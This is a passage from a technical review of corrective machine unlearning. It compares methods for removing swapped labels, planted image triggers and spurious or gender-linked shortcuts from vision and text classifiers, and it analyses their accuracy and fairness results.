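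Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the retain set, closed 88 per cent of the gap to retraining on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because fine-tuning had barely worked for Kurmanji and colleagues. In their CIFAR-5 experiment it lowered the IC error only from 56 to 52 per cent, and on the full CIFAR-10 it left 255 of the 356 confusions.

Memorisation may account for the difference. Kurmanji and colleagues used no data augmentation, and their original ResNets fitted every CIFAR training label, right or wrong. Such a network makes hardly any errors on the retain set, so further training on that set produces very small gradients and barely changes the network. *Forget or Fine-tune?* used random crops and flips in both the original training and unlearning, which gives the network new versions of the retained images to learn from. Goel and colleagues trained the original model with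 early stopping and CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. Both techniques reduced memorisation of the wrong labels, and the same unlearning method then removed more of the confusion. Changing the last 10 layers of a network trained this way worked almost as well as changing the last 50 layers of an ordinary one.

On Food-101N, the best method recovered about 60 per cent of the gap in 41 minutes, compared with 422 minutes for retraining. The evidence is weaker here because each method was run only once, and the differences between the four methods that used retained images are too small to rank them. Overall accuracy also does not distinguish remaining confusions between similar dishes from new errors that the repair introduced.

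## Repairing a model when only some of the wrong labels are known

The tests on swapped labels gave each method a complete list of the wrong labels, which developers rarely have. In 2024 Goel and colleagues used the term "corrective unlearning" for removing the harm done by bad training data when developers have identified only part of that data.

### What corrective unlearning measures

Goel and colleagues define the problem with these terms:

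- The **manipulated set** contains every training example with a wrong label or an altered image, whether or not anyone has found it.
- The **identified fraction** is the share of the manipulated set that developers have found. The examples they have found form the forget set.
- The **affected domain** consists of all inputs on which the bad data harms the model, including new ones. If cats and dogs have swapped labels, it is every image of a cat or a dog.
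- **Corrected accuracy** is the accuracy on unseen images from the affected domain, scored against their true labels.
- **Retained accuracy** is the accuracy on all other unseen images.

A good method reaches a high corrected accuracy while the identified fraction is still small. The forget error plays no part in either score.

The definition assumes the forget set is a random sample of the manipulated set. Checking randomly chosen images by hand satisfies this assumption. A filter that flags the most suspicious labels probably does not, because it tends to find obvious mistakes and miss subtle ones.

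### An example with 1,000 swapped labels

Suppose a training set has 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, and 500 of each are labelled as the other. Auditors find 300 of these 1,000 wrong labels, 150 in each class, so the identified fraction is 0.3. The retain set then holds 4,850 cats, of which 350 are still labelled "dog", so the share of cats with a wrong label has fallen only from 10 to 7.2 per cent.

Retraining without the 300 images known to be mislabelled removes all their influence, which would satisfy a privacy request. But the new network still trains on the other 700 wrong labels, and if it memorises them, it will misclassify all 700 of those images. It might classify 90 per cent of the 300 forgotten images correctly, because it never trained on their wrong labels. The forget error, measured against those wrong labels, would then be at least 90 per cent, but the network would classify only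 270 of the 1,000 mislabelled images correctly. The reference for success is therefore a network trained without any of the manipulated data, which developers cannot produce unless they find all of it.

Methods that forget and then restore performance on the retain set can also relearn the undiscovered wrong labels still in that set. Suppose the forgetting carries over to similar images, so that the network now gives "dog" a probability of only 0.1 for an undiscovered cat labelled "dog". The next restoring step raises that cat's dog score with a strength of 1 minus the label's probability, which is 0.9. For a correctly labelled cat with a probability of 0.95, the strength is only 0.05. The wrong label therefore has 18 times the effect of the correct one, and its effect grows the better the forgetting carries over.

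One could try to use the 300 known images to find the other 700, but Goel and colleagues point out that this adds a statistical problem to the computational one. Finding the rest should be easy when the fault is conspicuous, the data is simple and many cases are known, but results from learning theory suggest that it may be impossible when the fault is subtle, the data is complex and few cases are known.

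### The 2024 benchmark

Goel and colleagues tested five methods on two faults, swapped labels and a planted trigger. For the first, they exchanged half the labels between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 (10 per cent of the training data) and between maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100 (1 per cent). For the second, they added a tiny white patch to the bottom right corner of 500 training images (1 per cent of the data) and labelled them all class zero. A network trained on this data tends to assign any image with the patch to class zero. The team varied the fraction of altered images that was identified from 10 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and ran each test three times.

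On the label swap, the methods behaved as follows:

- **Retraining** improved steadily as the identified fraction grew and was best when the list was complete.
- **Fine-tuning** all layers on the retain set also helped, and worked better than SCRUB.
- **SCRUB** improved gradually with the identified fraction, but on CIFAR-10 it cost an average of 3.3 points of retained accuracy.
- **Bad-T** again did poorly.
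- **Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD)**, a method that shrinks selected weights, did not improve on the original model at any identified fraction.

The results for the trigger were very different. Retraining did not help until developers had identified more than 80 per cent of the manipulated images, so 100 undiscovered images out of 50,000 were enough to preserve the fault. SSD removed most of the effect when only 10 per cent were known.

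Counting the labels that remain in the retain set helps to explain why retraining improves gradually in one case and abruptly in the other:

| Identified fraction | Retained cats with the label "dog" | Retained images with the patch that have the label of class zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 41% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 80% | 17% | 100% |

Each swapped label that developers find makes the training data about cats a little more accurate. Removing some of the images with the patch makes them rarer, but every remaining one is still labeled class zero. Schoepf and colleagues make the more general point that a network can learn a regular pattern from a few examples and then apply it to other images, whereas wrong labels with nothing in common do little harm beyond the images that carry them.

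The number of classes also matters. Goel and colleagues repeated the trigger test on PCam, a collection of lymph node scans with two classes, cancer and no cancer. SCRUB worked well there even when much of the bad data was unknown, because moving away from the wrong label leaves only the right one.

When the researchers swapped only a few labels, the swap had no clear effect on results for unseen images, but the networks still gave wrong answers for the mislabelled training images. A test on new images alone would have missed this fault. For each method, Goel and colleagues chose the settings with the best average of validation accuracy and the share of forget-set images whose predicted class changed. This rule doesn't need correct labels, but it is imperfect because it counts a change from "dog" to "frog" as much as a change from "dog" to "cat".

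### Why dampening removes triggers but not swaps

SSD, which Foster and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires no further training. It estimates how sensitive the loss is to each weight, once on the forget set and once on the retain set, usually by averaging the squared slope of the loss. A weight's relative importance is its forget-set estimate divided by its retain-set estimate. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, SSD divides the weight by an amount proportional to the ratio. For example, if the threshold is 50 and the divisor is the ratio over 50, a weight with a ratio of 800 shrinks to a sixteenth of its size, while a weight with a ratio of 40 doesn't change.

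SSD never trains on the retain set, so undiscovered wrong labels there cannot teach the model the fault again. They do count towards the retain-set sensitivity. But if developers have found 50 of the 500 images with the patch, the other 450 make up less than 1 per cent of the retain set, so a weight that mainly affects the response to the trigger still has a much higher sensitivity on the 50 known images than on the retain set.

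Goel and colleagues found evidence that a trigger depends on a few weights, while class confusion depends on many. A few weights reached values of around 800 for the trigger, but none reached 200 for the label swap.

A second reason is probably that a network with a trigger can already classify the same images correctly without the patch, so weakening its response to the patch restores the correct answer. After a half-and-half label swap, the network has to learn something new, which shrinking weights cannot achieve.

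SSD took an average of 1.8 minutes, compared with 50 for retraining, but it damaged the rest of the model. When it removed the trigger, retained accuracy fell by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. It did not repair the label swap at all, and retained accuracy still fell by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on CIFAR-100.

### SAP: starting from labels that are probably right

Later methods try different ways to avoid relearning the fault. Scaled Activation Projection (*SAP*; Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) does not use a forget set. It selects the 1,000 training images on which the original model has the lowest loss and treats their labels as correct, on the assumption that a network fits correct labels more easily than wrong ones.

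The method then runs these images through the network and records the inputs to each layer. A standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, finds the main directions in which these inputs vary and the share *s* of the variation that each direction explains. SAP multiplies each direction by

*k* = *as* / ((*a* − 1)*s* + 1)

The constant *a* controls how much of each direction's strength the filter keeps, and a value of 30,000 worked well in most tests on artificial label noise. At that value, a direction that explains a thousandth of the variation keeps 97 per cent of its strength, while one that explains a millionth keeps 3 per cent. The method builds this filter into the layer's weights in a single update. It assumes that a network memorises wrong labels through unusual activity that the trusted images rarely produce.

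Kodge and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of label noise. In one, they changed a quarter of all labels to a random other class. In the other, they swapped a quarter of the labels within two pairs of similar classes, cats with dogs and trucks with automobiles. The table shows test accuracy across all classes.

| Method | Labels that the method received as known | Random wrong labels | Swaps within similar pairs |
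|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| Training on correct labels only | All | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 correct | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| SCRUB | 1,000 correct, 200 wrong | 83.8% | 88.0% |
| SSD | 5,000 correct, 1,000 wrong | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| SAP | None | 85.5% | 87.9% |

SAP recovered 46 per cent of the lost accuracy when the wrong labels were random, but only 22 per cent when similar classes, such as cats and dogs, were mislabelled as each other. Fine-tuning and SCRUB did slightly better on these pairs, though the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. SAP's weaker result is plausible because it preserves features common to correctly labelled images, and confusion between cats and dogs probably involves those same features.

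The method is practical because Kodge and colleagues could tune it on validation images that contained the same label noise, and they tried only 16 settings, compared with about 675 for SCRUB. It also helped with naturally occurring errors, raising a vision transformer's accuracy from 69.1 to 71.4 per cent on Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photos with unreliable labels. But the choice of trusted images depends on most labels being right. If half the labels in a class were wrong, as in the 2024 benchmark, a low loss would be a poor guide to which images to trust.

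### REM: moving the fault into spare neurons

Schoepf and colleagues accept that training on the retain set will bring the fault back, and try to control where in the network it ends up. Their method, Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), works as follows:

1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. Raise the error on the forget set, changing only the original part of the network, until it predicts the wrong label for no more than 20 per cent of those images. The method uses a relative of gradient ascent that is less prone to collapse.
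3. Train the enlarged network on all the training data, including the known bad examples. Every image passes through the whole original part but only through a fifth of the new neurons. All forget-set images share the same fifth, while each other image gets its own random selection. Meanwhile, keep raising the forget-set error in the original part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of epochs, then discard the new neurons.

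The shared neurons come to carry the effect of the wrong labels. The neurons selected for an undiscovered mislabeled example overlap with these shared neurons by a fifth on average, so the network can fit the wrong label there instead of changing its original part.

The main experiment used 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-9 with half the usual capacity. These figures average over random wrong labels, swapped classes and triggers, with 10 to 100 per cent of the bad data known:

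| Method | Corrupted training images classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Gradient ascent did better on average than retraining here, which surprised Schoepf and colleagues. It never uses the retain set, so it cannot relearn undiscovered faults, and it stopped at the same 20 per cent threshold as REM. However, it did poorly on less regular faults and lowered test accuracy by about 3 points.

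When the only faults were random wrong labels and half of them were known, REM classified 75 to 77 per cent of the mislabelled images correctly over three runs, with a test accuracy of 89 to 90 per cent. REM took 10.7 per cent of the original training time, but it requires the full training set and enough memory for the extra neurons. In a full-size network, which memorises more, REM's average accuracy on the corrupted images fell to 65.4 per cent, still well above the 44.1 per cent for retraining.

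### RELOAD: inferring the forget set from a stored gradient

RELOAD, which combines one step of gradient ascent with resetting some weights and further training, does not need the forget images. Newatia and colleagues store the gradient of the loss over all the training data when the original training ends. Since this is a sum over examples, subtracting the retain set's gradient leaves the forget set's:

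∇*L*(forget set) = ∇*L*(all training data) − ∇*L*(retain set)

The ascent step follows this difference. For each weight, the method then divides the size of the difference by the size of the full gradient, and it resets the weights with the lowest ratios. Newatia and colleagues reason that a small gradient means a weight already fits the forget set closely. Developers who still have the mislabeled images can compute the forget-set gradient directly, so the stored gradient is useful mainly for privacy.

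Newatia and colleagues ran RELOAD on the 2024 benchmark. They report that when only a small fraction of the wrong labels had been identified, it had higher corrected accuracy than earlier methods in most experiments, including on swapped labels. This is puzzling because RELOAD finishes by training on a retain set that still contains most of the wrong labels. Perhaps the final training ends before the network memorises them again.

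On swapped labels, RELOAD lowered retained accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.5 to 5.2 points on CIFAR-100, while retraining raised it by about a point. RELOAD took 14 to 40 per cent as long as retraining. It was less reliable in a variant of the trigger test where developers correct the images they have found and return them to the training data. On CIFAR-100 with 100 manipulated images, retained accuracy fell from 74 to 1 per cent, the level of random guessing.

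## Repairing reliance on spurious cues and protected attributes

A classifier that relies on the background or on a person's gender treats groups unequally. Overall accuracy and the forget error can both fail to reveal this, so researchers use separate fairness measures.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity requires a classifier to give the positive answer equally often in every group. A smile detector satisfies it if it labels the same share of women and men "smiling", regardless of how many in each group are actually smiling.

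Equalised odds takes the true answer into account. It requires the detector to identify smiles equally often in women and men who are smiling (equal true-positive rates), and to wrongly label women and men who are not smiling as "smiling" equally often (equal false-positive rates). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true-positive rates. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) uses equal opportunity alongside parity to evaluate unlearning on credit and recidivism data.

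Suppose 600 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men in a test set are smiling. Five detectors could give these results:

| Detector | True-positive rate, women / men | False-positive rate, women / men | Called "smiling", women / men | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 95% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 65% / 35% | 30 points | 89% |
| Equal error rates | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% | 58% / 42% | 16 points | 90% |
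| Perfect | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 40% | 20 points | 100% |
| Coin toss | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always "not smiling" | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0 | 50% |

The perfect detector fails demographic parity because the women in this test set really do smile more often. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses when a classifier can satisfy both measures. If a share *b* of a group is smiling, the detector calls this share of the group "smiling":

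*b* × (true-positive rate) + (1 − *b*) × (false-positive rate)

When both groups have the same two rates, the parity gap is the difference in *b* multiplied by the difference between the rates. For the second detector, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The gap is zero only if both groups smile equally often or the two rates are equal, and a detector with equal rates gives no information about who is smiling. The coin toss and the constant answer have equal rates, so they satisfy both fairness measures perfectly.

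### What deletion leaves behind

An obvious repair is to unlearn the examples that taught the model the shortcut. But a shortcut is a correlation across the whole training set, and deleting examples can leave it in place or reverse it. This is what happens to the Waterbirds training set under different choices:

| Images deleted | Waterbirds on water / land | Landbirds on water / land | Share on water, waterbirds / landbirds |
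|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,057 / 56 | 184 / 3,498 | 95% / 5% |
| All waterbirds on water | 0 / 56 | 184 / 3,498 | 0% / 5% |
| All bias-aligned images | 0 / 56 | 184 / 0 | 0% / 100% |
| All but 3 waterbirds on water | 3 / 56 | 184 / 3,498 | 5% / 5% |

Deleting every bias-aligned image makes the background a perfect predictor of the label again, but with the association reversed. The last option removes the correlation but leaves 59 waterbirds against 3,682 landbirds.

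A classifier with only two weights illustrates a further problem with raising the error on bias-aligned images. Suppose its score for "waterbird" is the shape weight times the shape feature, plus the background weight times the background feature. Each feature is 1 if it suggests a waterbird and −1 if it suggests a landbird. The shape weight is 1 and the background weight is 2, so the classifier relies too much on the background.

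A gull over the ocean gets a score of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.953. One unit step of gradient ascent on this image lowers both weights by 0.047, because both features supported the prediction. Further steps also lower both equally, so when the shape weight reaches zero, the background weight is still 1 and the classifier relies on the background alone.

*Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* finds that when deep networks are made to forget a whole biased class, they mainly lose the shortcut and keep the features that define the class.

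### Fast Model Debias

*Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a three-step method that uses pairs of examples differing only in the misleading attribute.

The first step measures the bias. For each example *c*, they construct a counterfactual *c̄* with the attribute changed and everything else the same. The bias is the average change in the model's predicted probability:

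*B* = mean of |*P*(*c*) − *P*(*c̄*)|

A value of 0 means that changing the attribute makes no difference, and 1 is the maximum.

The second step traces the bias back to the training data with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. For training example *k*, the effect on the bias is

influence of *k* = −∇*B* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*ₖ

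Here ∇*L*ₖ is the gradient of the loss on that example, and *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the slopes of the training loss change with the weights. The product *H*⁻¹∇*L*ₖ estimates how far and in which direction the weights would move if the example were absent. Multiplying by ∇*B* gives the resulting estimated change in bias. An example with positive influence is called harmful because it increases the bias. On digits with added colours, the most harmful examples were bias-aligned and the most helpful were bias-conflicting.

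The third step changes the weights. Removing the *K* most harmful examples would mean adding *H*⁻¹∇*L*ₖ for each of them, which is a Newton step, a gradient step rescaled by the Hessian. Chen and colleagues also subtract the same quantity for the counterfactual:

*w*⁺ = *w* + Σ *H*⁻¹(∇*L*(*c*) − ∇*L*(*c̄*))

A small set of example pairs from outside the training data is enough. In a test on two digits, using external pairs gave 90.42 per cent accuracy in 0.06 seconds, while removing harmful training examples gave 90.68 per cent in 37 seconds.

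The two-weight bird classifier shows why the pairing helps. The counterfactual of the gull over the ocean is the same gull over a forest, which gets a score of −1 and a probability of 0.269. If the Hessian is ignored, a unit step has these effects:

| Part of the update | Shape weight | Background weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the gull over the ocean | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| Ordinary training on the gull over the forest | +0.731 | −0.731 |
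| Both together | +0.684 | −0.778 |

Ordinary training on the bias-conflicting image produces nearly all of the correction, and raising the error on the other image adds very little. The same update lowers the background weight by 0.538 even when that weight is already zero, so too large a step would teach the classifier that water indicates a landbird.

### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three main data sets. Coloured MNIST contains handwritten digits, and each digit usually has its own colour. In CelebA, the tasks were to predict blond hair and attractiveness, with gender as the misleading attribute. In Adult, which comes from the 1994 US census, the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

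| Task | Accuracy measure | Accuracy before → after | Bias before → after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, 99.5% bias-aligned | Test set | 38.59% → 71.70% | 0.586 → 0.303 | 59 s |
| Coloured MNIST, 99% | Test set | 51.34% → 80.04% | 0.493 → 0.204 | 48 s |
| Coloured MNIST, 95% | Test set | 77.63% → 89.26% | 0.259 → 0.119 | 56 s |
| CelebA, blond hair | Worst group | 47.36% → 87.15% | 0.421 → 0.072 | 191 s |
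| CelebA, attractiveness | Worst group | 40.59% → 68.16% | 0.370 → 0.127 | 187 s |
| Adult, gender | Test set | 85.40% → 81.89% | 0.0195 → 0.0005 | 2.5 s |
| Adult, race | Test set | 84.57% → 83.80% | 0.0089 → 0.0013 | 2.5 s |

The result for blond hair is the most impressive. Average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, and the debiasing methods that retrain the network took 7 to 19 hours. The repair was less complete on the digits, where changing the colour still had about half its original effect.

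The Adult results are harder to interpret because the measured bias was tiny before unlearning. Chen and colleagues change only a person's gender, leaving features such as occupation and marital status as they were. A model can still infer gender from those features, and *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) points out the same weakness in simply leaving protected attributes out of a model. In a logistic regression on the same data, the counterfactual bias was 0.0019 after unlearning, but the demographic parity gap was still 0.144.

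CelebA has no photos of the same person with a different gender, so Chen and colleagues matched pictures of different people with similar attributes. Their pairs therefore differ in more than gender. The method also requires labels for the protected attribute and access to the model's weights. Its theory assumes a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks do not have, so they changed only the final layer in their experiments.

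In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) address the risk of overcorrection. They removed each training example in the Adult dataset in turn and found that most examples in a typical forget set contribute little to the unfairness. Unlearning them all equally strongly can overcorrect borderline cases and reverse the bias. Removing the examples that most harm fairness also does not reliably improve accuracy, since the correlation between the effects on fairness and accuracy was only −0.11.

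The method gives each example its own weight, chosen to reduce the estimated bias without letting the total correction exceed the measured bias or the estimated loss on validation data rise. The weights can therefore increase the influence of helpful examples and reduce that of harmful ones.

### Five methods on three kinds of bias

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* compares several approaches on the same data. For CUB-200, a collection of photos of 200 bird species, the forget set is the most distant third of the photos. For CIFAR-10, it is the half of the bird training images that have a red patch. For the CelebA smile detector, it is the over-represented group, apparently smiling women.

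Gradient ascent in this comparison also trains on the retain set, weighting the two average losses equally. That corresponds to a β of 0.5 in NegGrad+, far below the 0.95 or more that Kurmanji and colleagues used to keep training stable. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some layers, the product of two narrow matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a rank-8 correction has 8,192 trainable weights, compared with 262,144 in the full layer. SCRUB uses a retrained network as its teacher here, so it requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

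The table shows test accuracy, then the percentage reductions in the parity gap and the equalised-odds gap. A negative number means the gap widened.

| Method | Distant birds: accuracy | Parity / odds | Red patch: accuracy | Parity / odds | Smiles: accuracy | Parity / odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.69% | – | 85.50% | – | 94.20% | – |
| Retraining | 63.03% | 94.5 / 51.7 | 75.70% | 83.3 / 83.3 | 92.33% | −29.6 / 1.5 |
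| Gradient ascent | 64.41% | 93.8 / 41.8 | 78.30% | −9.5 / −9.5 | 50.90% | 97.4 / 98.1 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 57.47% | 88.5 / −11.1 | 79.00% | 30.3 / 30.3 | 88.25% | −11.8 / 18.8 |
| SCRUB | 45.72% | 91.9 / 8.5 | 84.70% | 22.1 / 22.1 | 91.01% | 57.6 / −71.1 |
| Fast Model Debias | 65.13% | 94.9 / 46.6 | 80.40% | −34.7 / −34.7 | – | – |

On the distant birds, every method cut the parity gap by at least 88 per cent but also lowered accuracy by at least 13 points. Some of the apparent gain in fairness may therefore come from the models getting worse on all the birds.

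The methods differ more on the red patch, which is a sharply defined cue. Low-rank fine-tuning narrowed the gap by 30 per cent, but the network then recognised only 48.7 per cent of the training birds with the patch, down from 99.8 per cent. SCRUB narrowed the gap by 22 per cent and lowered test accuracy by less than one point, which might be the better trade-off.

Gradient ascent widened the gap. According to the paper, this happened because nothing in the procedure rules out other cues tied to the patch, so the network can switch to those. The counterfactual method did worst, because its data set covered the patch on birds without a matching change to other classes. The absence of the patch then became a new shortcut, according to the paper. A symmetrical set would also add the patch to cats, trucks and other classes, so that the network could learn that the patch can appear with any class.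 The experiment is weak evidence about Chen and colleagues' own procedure, because it replaced the Newton step with ordinary fine-tuning and an additional loss term.

In the smile detector, even retraining widened the parity gap by 30 per cent. If the forget set does consist of smiling women, this is the same problem as deleting waterbirds on water, because the remaining smiling faces are mostly men and smiling becomes associated with men instead. SCRUB narrowed the parity gap by 58 per cent but widened the equalised-odds gap by 71 per cent, so measuring only the parity gap would make it look like a repair.

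### How a useless smile detector got the best score

On CelebA, gradient ascent narrowed the two fairness gaps by 97 and 98 per cent, but it also reduced test accuracy to near chance and made the network misclassify almost the whole forget set. About half the faces in CelebA are smiling, so one would expect these results from a network that labels almost everyone "not smiling" regardless of the image. Such a network has small fairness gaps because it gives nearly all women and men the same label.

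It nevertheless got the highest composite score, 0.77, ahead of 0.54 for low-rank fine-tuning and 0.42 for SCRUB. The composite, called Co-BUM (Concerted Bias and Unlearning Metric), is a weighted harmonic mean of five scores *s*ᵢ with weights αᵢ:

Co-BUM = Σαᵢ / Σ(αᵢ / *s*ᵢ)

The five scores cover accuracy, fairness, privacy, speed and "quality", which is higher when accuracy on the forget set is lower. Accuracy and fairness each have a weight of 0.25 and the other three each have a weight of 1, so accuracy makes up only 7 per cent of the total weight.

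The accuracy score averages the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain set and the test set, each divided by the retrained model's. Gradient ascent scores 0.58. If the reported total of 0.77 is right, raising the accuracy score to a perfect 1 would increase the total only to 0.80.

The quality score is an even bigger problem. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set to the retrained model's. An unlearned model that matched retraining exactly would score 0, which would make the harmonic mean 0 as well. Gradient ascent scores 0.96, low-rank fine-tuning 0.19 and SCRUB 0.09. Because the labels in this forget set are correct, a model scores higher by misclassifying smiling faces.

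The printed formula does not reproduce all the paper's scores either. SCRUB's quality score alone would keep its total below 0.33, but the paper reports 0.42. The ranking is a poor guide for choosing a method, and the separate accuracy and fairness figures are much more informative.

### Shortcuts that remain in the features

Unlearning can target the association between the cue and the label instead of raising the error on a set of images. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, adapted four unlearning methods to do this. The adapted methods are meant to make the attribute hard to predict from the network's features within each class, while preserving accuracy on the class labels. For example, the network should still recognise waterbirds, but its features should no longer reveal whether a given waterbird is on water.

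Repair hardly changed how well the background could be identified from the network's features. A simple classifier trained on the features of the original Waterbirds network identified the background within each class 85.0 per cent of the time. The average for the repaired networks, including some that Lu and Ji repaired without unlearning, was 84.6 per cent.

A network can retain information without using it, so Lu and Ji also tested whether the shortcut could return. Within each class, they found the direction in feature space that separates the two attribute groups. They tripled each test image's deviation from the class average along this direction and passed the result to the network's final layer. The table shows accuracy on the worst group before and after this change. In SpuCoDogs, most small dogs are photographed indoors and most big dogs outdoors.

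| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.8% → 4.5% | 36.7% → 13.9% | 33.4% → 2.0% |
| Retraining on balanced groups | 50.3% → 47.3% | 80.6% → 77.9% | 77.4% → 75.2% |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9% → 10.7% | 81.8% → 46.1% | 70.6% → 34.4% |
| Adapted SCRUB | 28.3% → 8.4% | 57.2% → 24.4% | 55.8% → 10.0% |
| Adapted SalUn | 20.6% → 7.8% | 82.8% → 53.9% | 68.0% → 23.6% |
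| Adapted SSD | 36.8% → 16.7% | 81.1% → 33.3% | 64.6% → 43.6% |

On CelebA, three of the four unlearning methods matched balanced retraining before the test, but their accuracy then collapsed, while the retrained network's accuracy barely changed. Changes in random directions had almost no effect, so the drop is specific to the shortcut.

The test is deliberately harsh. Tripling the deviation lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by an average of 32 points across the repaired networks, while a change of a quarter of the original deviation lowered it by only 4 points. This suggests that the repaired models could fail on photos where the cue is unusually strong, but it does not mean that they fail on ordinary photos.

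Lu and Ji then retrained only the final layer of the NegGrad+ network, using both normal and altered features. This removed most of the vulnerability and raised ordinary worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.9 to 52.8 per cent, but lowered it on CelebA from 81.8 to 50.6 per cent.

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, also work on the final layer, and they change just one weight per class. They treat the cue as if it were a class of its own. A copy of the network learns to recognise it, for instance by telling water from land, with all but the last layer frozen. This reveals which connection carries most of the information about the cue. In the original network, they then change the weight *w*ⱼ of that connection towards

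−(‖*w*‖² − *w*ⱼ² + 1) / *w*ⱼ

where *w* is the list of all the weights that feed the class. At this value, the new decision boundary is at right angles to the old one. A full change usually goes too far, so a second setting controls how much of it to apply.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3 to 93.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 48.8 to 84.9 per cent on CelebA. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.9 to 90.3 per cent. Hakemi and colleagues describe the method as needing no group labels, but their rule for choosing the edit's strength depends on worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to measure. *Don't Forget Too Much* (2024) likewise unlearns a feature instead of a set of examples, and its two fairness gaps shrank gradually as unlearning progressed.

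### Harm to related groups

Unlearning one group can also change how a model treats similar groups. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* using CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. They used CLIP to sort CelebA faces into young women, young men, old women and old men, then blocked the category "young woman".

In the smallest of three CLIP models, accuracy on old women rose from 25.8 to 97.0 per cent because the model could no longer classify them as young women. It classified most young women as old women rather than young men, because it represents faces of the same gender as more alike than faces of the same age.

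Haruna and colleagues also report that the parity gap widened from 0.73 to 0.97. They define this gap as the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across the four groups. If a method stops the model from ever predicting one group, accuracy for that group falls to zero and the gap must be large. The wider gap is therefore not evidence of anything beyond the successful removal. The experiment also edits the categories that CLIP can choose from, not the influence of any training data.

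*Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a more realistic repair. The paper uses ToxiGen, a collection of about 250,000 machine-generated sentences about 13 social groups, roughly half of them toxic. Cheng and colleagues relabelled all the toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal and trained a text classifier on the result. The classifier learned to label most such sentences as normal.

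These mislabelled sentences form the forget set. The retain set consists of harmless sentences about LGBTQ people, which Cheng and colleagues call adjacent, and all sentences about other groups, which they call remote. The adjacent sentences have the same subject as the forget set and carried the same label, "normal", so pushing the classifier away from "normal" on the toxic sentences can easily make it call the harmless ones toxic too.

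The method has two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote sentences at its original level. A penalty enforces this limit and grows whenever the remote loss rises too far. This stage leaves out the adjacent sentences because their gradients conflict with those of the forget set.

The second stage repairs the damage to the adjacent sentences. It takes the gradient that would lower the loss on these sentences and removes any component that would change the loss on the other two sets. In an experiment on images, a model repaired by this method alone recognised 19 per cent of the forgotten images again, because the loss on some images in the forget set fell almost to zero while the loss on others rose, leaving the average unchanged.

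Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the losses from before and after an update and compare them in order using the Wasserstein-2 distance. Losses of 5 and 5 have the same average as losses of 0 and 10, but the distance between the two pairs is 5.

The table shows the share of sentences each model classified correctly, with toxic sentences scored against their true label. The first two columns cover training sentences and the last covers new ones. Of the methods new here, ℓ1-sparse fine-tunes the model while shrinking its weights, DELETE trains on modified outputs of the original model, and GDR adjusts gradients that conflict.

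| Method | Toxic, about LGBTQ people | Harmless, about LGBTQ people | About other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% |
| Retraining | 91.4% | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.0% | 99.9% | 84.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 53.7% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 54.4% | 86.3% | 79.5% |
| MUNBa | 48.9% | 99.3% | 85.4% |
| SSD | 32.2% | 91.8% | 84.5% |
| SCRUB | 43.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
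| SalUn | 86.3% | 60.8% | 81.1% |
| DELETE | 57.1% | 67.9% | 75.7% |
| GDR | 79.5% | 86.2% | 85.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 88.1% | 88.9% | 85.2% |

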